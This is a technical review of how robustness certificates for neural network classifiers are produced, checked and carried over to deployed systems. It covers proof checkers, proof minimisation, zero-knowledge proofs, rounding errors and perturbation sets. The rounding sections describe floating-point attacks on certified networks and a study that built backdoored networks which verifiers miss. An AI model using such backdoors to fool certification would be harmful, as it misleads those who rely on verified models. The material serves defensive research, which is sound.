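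Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the C++ checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers, and programmers can prove theorems about the same code that they run. On ACAS Xu proofs, the new checker was about 150 times slower than the original, but it checked each proof in less than 40 minutes. The researchers had only begun to prove the new checker correct.

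A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, had proved the central parts:

- If the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution.
- The two branches of a ReLU split together cover every solution.
- Each of Marabou's eight rules for ReLU lemmas is valid.

The first of these needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that a contradiction rules out a solution. The other half, that a contradiction exists whenever there is no solution, matters for the verifier but not for the checker.

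They left one theorem for future work: if the checker accepts an entire tree, the problem has no counterexample. Proving it looks like a routine step from the parts to the whole, but until someone does, the code that connects the parts could still contain a bug, for example where it passes bounds from a split to its branches.

Checking proofs with this assurance is much slower. On 90 problems about robot navigation, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, or roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues believe most of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make theorems easier to prove, so a faster version may be possible.

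### Smaller proofs, including some for text

Marabou records lemmas as soon as it finds them, before it knows whether the proof will need them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method for removing the unnecessary ones. The first stage marks the lemmas that each leaf uses, then the lemmas that those depend on, and deletes the rest.

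The second stage uses the slack in each contradiction, which is how far the sum falls below zero, to find lemmas that can be removed. In the two-word example, the lemma lowers the upper bound on the second ReLU's output from 1 to 0. Removing it would raise the leaf's sum from −0.5 to 0.5 and eliminate the contradiction, so the proof needs the lemma. If the constant in the margin were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the sum would be −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it, so the lemma could be removed.

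The published algorithm appears to have a small error. It drops a lemma even when doing so uses up the slack exactly, which at a leaf would leave 0 ≤ 0 instead of a contradiction. The checker would reject such a leaf, so a bug in the program that shortens proofs can break a valid proof, but it can't make a correct checker accept an invalid proof.

The next table gives averages per problem. An entry in a proof is a leaf or a lemma.

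| Benchmark | Entries before | Entries after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Images of digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky, a new test network | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

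For the images of digits, finding a proof took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking it originally took even longer. Shorter proofs also need less memory. On ACAS Xu, with a limit of 16 gigabytes, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 problems and solved 123. With the first stage alone, it never ran out of memory and solved 151.

The last row of the table shows the closest these proofs have come to covering a text classifier. Marabou took about 15 seconds on average to solve a safeNLP problem, and checking a shortened proof took about one second. Like every certificate on this benchmark, the proofs cover only the small network that comes after Sentence-BERT.

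### Which networks the proofs can cover

Marabou's proofs work for ReLUs and other functions made of straight pieces, such as max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. The 2022 paper left curved functions such as sigmoid and tanh for future work. LSTMs use both, and attention layers use products and softmax, so the proofs don't cover transformers or the LSTMs of Jia and colleagues.

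Network size is another limit. The largest network in the proof-minimisation experiments had seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou ran reasonably well, so the ones they left out were presumably too difficult for it.

A convolutional classifier with ReLUs would fit the format, and so would the typos in its input. The simplex that Huang and colleagues use for up to three typos can be written as linear constraints. Each corner gets a weight of at least zero, the weights add up to one, and the network's input is the weighted average of the corners. A review with 205 replaceable letters needs 206 weights. Marabou could then search for one proof that covers all 1,436,026 texts, but whether it finishes would depend on how many ReLUs it has to split.

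Better rules for ReLUs can reduce the number of splits. Many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, enclose each ReLU between straight lines instead of using only an interval. For t between −1 and 1,

ReLU(t) ≤ (t + 1)/2.

In the two-word classifier, the inputs of the two ReLUs are t and −t, where t = x₁ − x₂. Their upper limits add up to (t + 1)/2 + (−t + 1)/2 = 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. This proves robustness without splitting, which plain intervals couldn't do.

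A record for such a verifier could list the line it used for each ReLU. The checker could confirm that a line is valid just by comparing it with the ReLU at the two ends of the interval, because a ReLU's graph never rises above the line between two of its points. The checker would then add up the lines and compare the result with the claimed margin. Each new rule shortens some proofs, but it also has to be trusted.

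### Proofs about a simplified network

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a way to handle larger networks. The verifier first replaces the network with a smaller one and proves the property for the smaller network. A second proof shows that the smaller network's possible outputs always include the output of the original.

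CORA, the tool used for this, merges units with similar ranges of values. In the paper's example, it removes three units with values of 0, 0 and between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights are 1, 1 and −5, so together they add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. The smaller network adds this range instead of calculating the exact amount.

Later in the example, where the paper translates the smaller network for Marabou, it gives the range as −0.05 to 0.45, which seems to be wrong. At one input, the original network's output is 0.2 and the remaining units contribute 0.7. The printed range therefore puts the smaller network's outputs between 0.65 and 1.15, which excludes the original's output, whereas the correct range would put them between 0.15 and 0.25. Marabou could produce a valid proof about this smaller network, but it wouldn't apply to the original. The second proof is there to prevent this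 kind of mistake, since a checker would find that the range doesn't match the weights.

The paper describes work in progress, with no implementation or measurements. The authors expect smaller proofs because the networks are smaller, but the second proof and any failed attempts at simplification will take time too.

### Proving the verifier correct instead

Another option is to prove once that the verifier itself is correct, so that its individual answers don't need proofs. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a program as complex as Marabou. It is realistic for simpler programs, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) presents one example. Elboher and colleagues mention a related project, a language in which developers can define verifiers that use straight-line limits and prove those verifiers sound.

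A correctness proof would be especially useful for the Lipschitz certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, because their formula appears to be wrong for insertions and deletions. Anyone who tried to prove the program correct in a theorem prover would be unable to prove the faulty step.

With a verified program, someone who receives only the answer "robust" must either trust that the program produced it or run the program again. If the verifier supplies a proof tree for each answer, anyone can check the tree, regardless of which program wrote it.

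### Proof trees compared with enumeration records

A proof tree and an enumeration record are both long lists of entries, and checking an entry takes about the same amount of computation in each. To check a leaf or a lemma in a proof tree, the checker multiplies the network's equations by the stored numbers and adds them up, which uses each connection in the network about once. To check an entry in an enumeration record, it runs the classifier on a text, which also uses each connection about once. The record with fewer entries therefore usually takes less computation to check.

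A shortened safeNLP proof has about 10,000 entries. For the film review with 26 letters and 2,952 texts, checking a proof of that length would take more work than running the classifier on every text. For the review with 1,436,026 texts, checking it would take about 1/140 of the work. That advantage would disappear with the Imandra checker, which is about 2,000 times slower than the C++ version.

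A file of multipliers would be about as large as a file of scores. The safeNLP network needs about 258 equations: 128 for the inputs of its ReLUs, 128 that link each ReLU's input to its output, and 2 for the scores. With one four-byte multiplier per equation, 10,119 entries would take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 11.5 megabytes for the scores of 1,436,026 texts. Before minimisation, the same proof would have taken up about 57 megabytes.

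| | Enumeration record | Proof tree |
|---|---|---|
| One entry covers | one text | a whole group of inputs, or one bound |
| Number of entries | known in advance from the edit rules | unknown until the verifier finishes |
| Type of network | any | only straight pieces, such as ReLUs |
| Who can check it | anyone who can run the classifier | only someone who has the weights |
| Trusted base | edit rules, generator, preprocessing, comparison code | edit rules, input region, preprocessing, equations, lemma rules, checker |

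Relying on a proof tree mainly adds the need to trust the equations that describe the classifier. An enumerator doesn't need these equations because it runs the classifier itself. If a program misreads the stride of an average-pooling layer, as auto_LiRPA did, and both the verifier and the checker use the equations it produces, the checker will accept a proof about the wrong network. The checker should therefore derive the equations from the model file with its own code.

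Even then, two programs may interpret the same file differently. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neither ONNX, the usual file format for networks, nor the query language VNN-LIB has a formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a formula.

A record must also cover every rival class. Isac and colleagues turned each robustness question about the digit images into nine problems, one for each wrong digit, and each problem needs its own proof. If a record contains only eight valid proofs, the checker has to detect that the ninth is missing. Otherwise it would repeat the error of the verifier that reported only the result for the last rival.

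Random spot checks are no safer for proof trees than for enumeration, since a single false leaf can hide a counterexample. But both kinds of record are easy to divide among many computers. Each text in an enumeration can be checked separately, and so can each leaf of a proof tree once the checker has confirmed the lemmas and splits above it.

### Checking without the weights

Companies often keep a classifier's weights secret. Outsiders then can't check a proof tree, because its equations contain the weights. They can re-run an enumeration only if the company allows millions of queries. Publishing all the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the company could have invented them or computed them with a different model.

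Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for this situation, because they let someone prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights but doesn't reveal them. It then runs the classifier and produces a cryptographic proof that the weights behind this commitment give the stated result. Forging a proof for a false result would require breaking the cryptography.

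An enumeration can use this in two ways. The company could supply one proof per text, each showing only that the margin is positive, and the outsider would use the counting method described earlier to check that the list of texts is complete. Alternatively, a single proof could cover the entire enumeration, including the program that generates the texts. The second option is more convenient for the outsider, who would check one proof instead of 1,436,026, but the company would still have to run the classifier on every text.

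The difficulty is that producing such a proof takes the company far more computation than the calculation itself. If it takes 1,000 times as long, the large encoder that processes 1,450 texts per second would need 11 days instead of 17 minutes for the largest film-review set, and one more typo would raise that to more than a year and a half.

A proof tree could reduce this work for networks that Marabou can handle. The company would find the tree in the ordinary way, keep it secret, and prove cryptographically only that the checker accepts it for the committed weights. For a tree of 10,000 entries, that proof would take roughly as much work as proving 10,000 runs of the classifier.

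In both cases, the outsider still needs the preprocessing code, the edit rules, and some assurance that the company uses the committed weights in its service. Many of these cryptographic systems also calculate with whole numbers, so the company may have to round the weights first, and the proof then applies to the rounded network.

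## Does a checked certificate hold for the classifier in use?

A proof can pass every check and still not apply to the classifier people use. It may assume exact arithmetic when the classifier rounds its results, or start from cleaner text than users send. The perturbation set may also leave out common typing errors or include edits that change the meaning.

### Rounding errors

Neural networks usually run in floating point, which rounds every result, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common for language models. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives about 1.008, the next number above 1 in this format. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because rounding removes each of them. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give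 the same result.

Many verifiers ignore rounding errors in the classifier, in their own calculations, or in both. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* how to use these errors to find counterexamples to certified results. They took images that a complete verifier called MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each one until the verifier only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted altered image with the lowest margin, and changed its pixels by tiny random amounts to try to make rounding push the margin below zero. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 came from one fast convolution algorithm, which has larger rounding errors than the others.

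This attack is harder on text. The brightness of an image can vary almost continuously, so Jia and Rinard could bring the lowest margin within about 10^−7 of zero. Text changes by whole characters, so a lowest margin that small would be a coincidence. But an attacker who can try many original texts may still find one, and an attacker who supplies the network can design it so that the attack works.

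### A backdoor triggered by rounding

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that work normally on some machines and give wrong answers on others. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few units that detect how the machine calculates. One detector computes

ω + 1 − ω, with ω = 2^24 = 16,777,216.

Part of the network computes (ω + 1) − ω. The result is 0 in FP32, where ω + 1 rounds back to ω, and 1 in a 64-bit format. The rest of the network uses this result to switch between right and wrong answers, so its accuracy is 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other.

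Three more detectors respond to the order of additions. The hardest one for verifiers adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. Adding these from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. They also ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, which differed in software, processor and batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together):

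| Trigger | Where it caused wrong answers | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | one of two formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, medium | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hard | none of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The medium detector is the most informative of the order tests, because it caused wrong answers in a real environment and six configurations still missed it. The hard detector has so far been only a theoretical danger. The networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. The result matters most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it has a certificate.

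A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still miss errors in the FP32 service. The Imandra proof checker of Desmartin and colleagues calculates with exact numbers, so it would evaluate ω + 1 − ω as 1, whereas FP32 can give 0 when ω is large. If the wrong answers appear only when the result is 0, the checker could accept a proof that is valid for the exact network but not for the FP32 service.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds on a sum enclose the deployed result if the verifier uses the same number format and order of additions as the classifier. This requires the classifier to always add in the same order. Jia and Rinard propose restricting the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. For example, if the restriction makes every exact sum a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error never exceeds 0.004, then rounding each sum to the nearest multiple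 of 0.01 recovers the exact value on any machine.

### Enumeration on one machine

Enumeration runs the deployed computation, so it avoids the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. But its result covers only the hardware, software and batch size used in that run.

Batch size can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. When the network with the easy order detector ran in the PyTorch library on a GPU, its accuracy was 98.11% in batches of ten images and 0.11% with one image at a time. An enumerator uses large batches because they are faster, but a service may process each text as it arrives. If a text classifier had a similar backdoor, it could give the right label in every run of the enumeration and still mislabel nearly every text in the service.

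An enumeration record should therefore also list the processor, software versions, number format and batch size. It is safest to enumerate with the same settings the service uses, even if that takes longer.

### How much the scores of ordinary classifiers vary

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers on five datasets, including film reviews and news, and kept the 158 that did clearly better than chance. Running the same text again in the same setting always gave identical scores. In FP32, changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved the probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In BF16, changing the batch size moved the probability for one prediction by 56.7 percentage points.

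The batch size of a busy service changes with the number of requests. In an analysis quoted by Simon Willison, the company Thinking Machines Lab gives this as the main reason online language models give different answers to the same prompt.

Some services save computation by converting the network's intermediate values to 8-bit whole numbers. If the program chooses the scale separately for each batch, other users' texts in the batch can affect a text's result. Kasa and colleagues saw this most clearly in fully generative classifiers, which compare how probable the text is under each class. In batches of 256, replacing the other texts changed about 3.7% of labels. A text then has no single margin m(z), so running it once during the enumeration doesn't prove what label it will get in other batches. Fixing the scale in advance removes the effect.

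Moving a classifier to a different kind of machine can have a larger effect. When Kasa and colleagues moved their models from FP32 on a GPU to 8-bit numbers on a CPU, about 0.3% of labels changed for BERT-based classifiers. For fully generative classifiers, an average of 5.6% of labels changed, and 39% changed for the worst model.

### Carrying a result over to another machine

A large enough margin can make a second enumeration unnecessary. Suppose no class score differs by more than ε between two machines. At worst, the correct class's score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε, so the margin falls by 2ε. Kasa and colleagues state this rule for single texts. If the limit ε holds for every text in a perturbation set, the rule extends to the whole set, which remains free of counterexamples if its lowest margin m* is above 2ε.

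Suppose an enumeration in FP32 gives m* = 0.31. Kasa and colleagues found that moving a text to another row of the batch changes its scores by about 0.00001. With that as ε, the result carries over as long as m* is above 0.00002, and 0.31 is far above that. But when they switched a fully generative classifier from FP32 to BF16, one score changed by up to 0.56. With that as ε, m* would have to be above 1.12, so 0.31 is too small.

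Even then, the stored scores reduce the work, because only texts with recorded margins of 1.12 or less need another run in BF16. Kasa and colleagues tested a similar method on ordinary predictions, and recomputing the 22% with the lowest margins caught all 44 label changes.

It's better to measure ε on the scores than on the probabilities, because a tester who looked only at the probabilities of confident predictions could badly underestimate it. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran language models 50 times per setting in BF16 on four types of processor. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied and those in the middle varied much more, but the scores varied by similar amounts throughout. The function that turns scores into probabilities causes this difference. With two classes, raising the margin by 0.2 moves a probability of 50% by about 5 percentage points,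 but one of 99.9% by only about 0.02 points.

An example from Yuan and colleagues illustrates the size of such changes. On one setup, a language model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between the two words' raw scores (logits) had changed by about 0.125, which is one rounding step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32.

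A random sample of the perturbation set can miss a few members whose variation exceeds the measured ε, so the measurement does not prove a limit. For an ordinary FP32 classifier, a lowest margin thousands of times larger than the measured variation is strong evidence that the certificate holds, but a proof requires either another full run or a mathematical limit on the rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed threshold, such as accepting any certificate with a margin above 0.01. Whoever supplies the network can multiply all its scores by ten million, which enlarges the rounding errors by the same factor. The threshold therefore has to be based on measurements of that network.

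### When the network receives a different text

One review in the dataset of Huang and colleagues reads "you 've seen them a million times ." A user would more likely type "You've seen them a million times." The two versions differ by a capital letter and two spaces. The perturbation set only allows letters to be replaced with neighbouring keys, so it doesn't contain the user's version at any radius.

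Suppose a more robust network has a certificate for the dataset's version of the review. The certificate also covers the user's version only if the service reliably converts that version to the dataset's format first. Otherwise, the certificate may be valid for a text that no user sends.

Two texts that look the same on screen can contain different characters in Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number. The "é" in "café" can be a single character, or an ordinary "e" followed by a separate accent character. Turning one form into the other takes two edits, a replacement and an insertion, so a certificate for one character edit doesn't cover the other spelling. Converting every text to one standard form before classification removes this difference.

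When a service truncates long texts, a typo near the beginning can remove words from the end, because tokenizers often split a misspelt word into more tokens than the correct one. Suppose a text has 510 tokens, the service keeps the first 512, and three typos near the beginning add two tokens each. The service then drops the last four of the 516 tokens, which may include the word that decides the label. An enumerator with a higher limit would run the classifier on all 516 and never test the shortened text.

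Kasa and colleagues measured a similar mismatch caused by padding, the meaningless tokens a program adds to texts of different lengths so that it can process them together at the same width. In their GPT-2 classifiers, the padding went on the left and counted towards the position numbers. A text of 30 tokens occupied positions 34 to 63 at a width of 64, but 98 to 127 at a width of 128. The network adds a different list of numbers for each position, so the same text produced a different input at each width. Changing the width changed the label in about one in five comparisons for these classifiers, but never for the BERT classifiers, which were padded on the right.

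The margin rule for rounding errors does not prevent this, because padding also changed labels that had wide margins. Numbering only the real tokens removes the problem if the classifier is trained with the same numbering.

An enumerator can avoid most of these mismatches by sending raw text through the service's own preprocessing. Interval bounds and proof trees start from the embeddings, after preprocessing, so a tester has to compare the verifier and the service directly. Both should produce identical token IDs, positions and padding for the original text and a sample of altered texts.

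### Common edits outside the set

A certificate covers only the edits its rules allow, which can be a much narrower set than the name suggests. Huang and colleagues' "keyboard typos" allow only one replacement per letter, although most letters have several neighbours on a keyboard. If each letter had five neighbours, a review would have 5³ = 125 times as many versions with exactly three typos, and their enumeration would cover only 0.8% of them. It would cover no versions with a missing or doubled letter.

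### Edits that change the meaning

The set can also contain unreasonable edits. Huang and colleagues built their synonym lists from word pairs in PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filtered the pairs automatically by part of speech. The filter allows the swap that produced "fails aloud in execution" because "loudly" and "aloud" are both adverbs. It doesn't test whether "aloud" makes sense after "fails".

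The altered review is odd English, but a reader would surely still read it as negative, so the classifier's new label, positive, is a real error. Few people would write that sentence, though.

Other edits change the correct label. D and F are neighbours on the keyboard, so a typo can turn "a dull evening" into "a full evening". If the classifier's label then changes from negative to positive, the new text is a counterexample under the formal definition, although the new label may well be right. A certificate for a set of edits that includes this typo would prove that the classifier gives both texts the same label, which is undesirable when their correct labels differ.

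Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with images. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find counterexamples, then checked whether each altered image could reasonably have the network's new label. For one network that recognises digits, their manual check found that 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, were not real errors. (The paper gives 12.86%, but that figure doesn't match its counts.) For a network that classifies small photographs, 35 of 615 counterexamples, or 5.7%, were not real errors.

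They also tried to replace the human judge with a vote among nine other digit classifiers. The vote identified only 35 of the 79 false alarms and misclassified 13 real errors as false alarms. Automatic filters for altered texts may have similar weaknesses.

The rates for text could be quite different, because changing one letter can produce another word, while changing one pixel rarely produces another digit. A direct test is to show readers the altered texts without the originals and ask them to choose a label. If they choose the original label for all of 100 randomly selected counterexamples, then with 95% confidence, at most about 3% of all the counterexamples are false alarms. Researchers could separately ask readers whether the text reads like something a person would write.

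Removing unreasonable edits never invalidates a certificate, because a classifier that labels every text in a set correctly also labels every text in any subset correctly. A counterexample may depend on one of the removed edits, in which case it no longer counts. Exhaustive accuracy on an overly broad set can therefore understate robustness to reasonable edits.

### Revising the set

An advantage of an explicit set of edits is that people can read and correct its rules. Anyone who objects to "aloud" can delete it from the list of substitutes for "loudly". If the enumerator continued past the first counterexample and stored all the scores, it can find the new lowest margin by ignoring the texts that contain "aloud", without running the classifier again.

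Allowing another edit requires some new runs, but usually far fewer than starting again. Suppose we allow a second possible typo for one letter in the 205-letter review, at radius three. The new typo can appear alone, with one of the 204 typos at other positions, or with two of them. That adds 1 + 204 + 20,706 = 20,911 texts, about 1.5% of the original set.

Two swaps that are harmless on their own can produce nonsense together, so reading the rules isn't enough to find every bad text. It also helps to read a random sample of the altered texts, especially those with the maximum number of edits.

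Regions of embedding space, such as safeNLP's 30-dimensional boxes, are much harder to inspect. Almost none of their points correspond to a sentence, so nobody can read through them and delete the ones that make no sense.

It's also unclear how many new paraphrases a box of this kind covers. Suppose someone fixes the directions of its sides in advance and fits it around 100 random paraphrases. In any one dimension, the next paraphrase from the same source has up to a 2 in 101 chance of falling outside their range. Over 30 dimensions, its chance of falling outside the box could be as high as 60 in 101, or 59%. If the dimensions were independent, it would be about 45%. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 5% would require fitting the box around 1,199 paraphrases.

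A larger box would cover more paraphrases but would also be harder to certify and more likely to include sentences with a different meaning. A tester can measure coverage by generating new paraphrases, checking that they keep the meaning, and counting how many the box contains.
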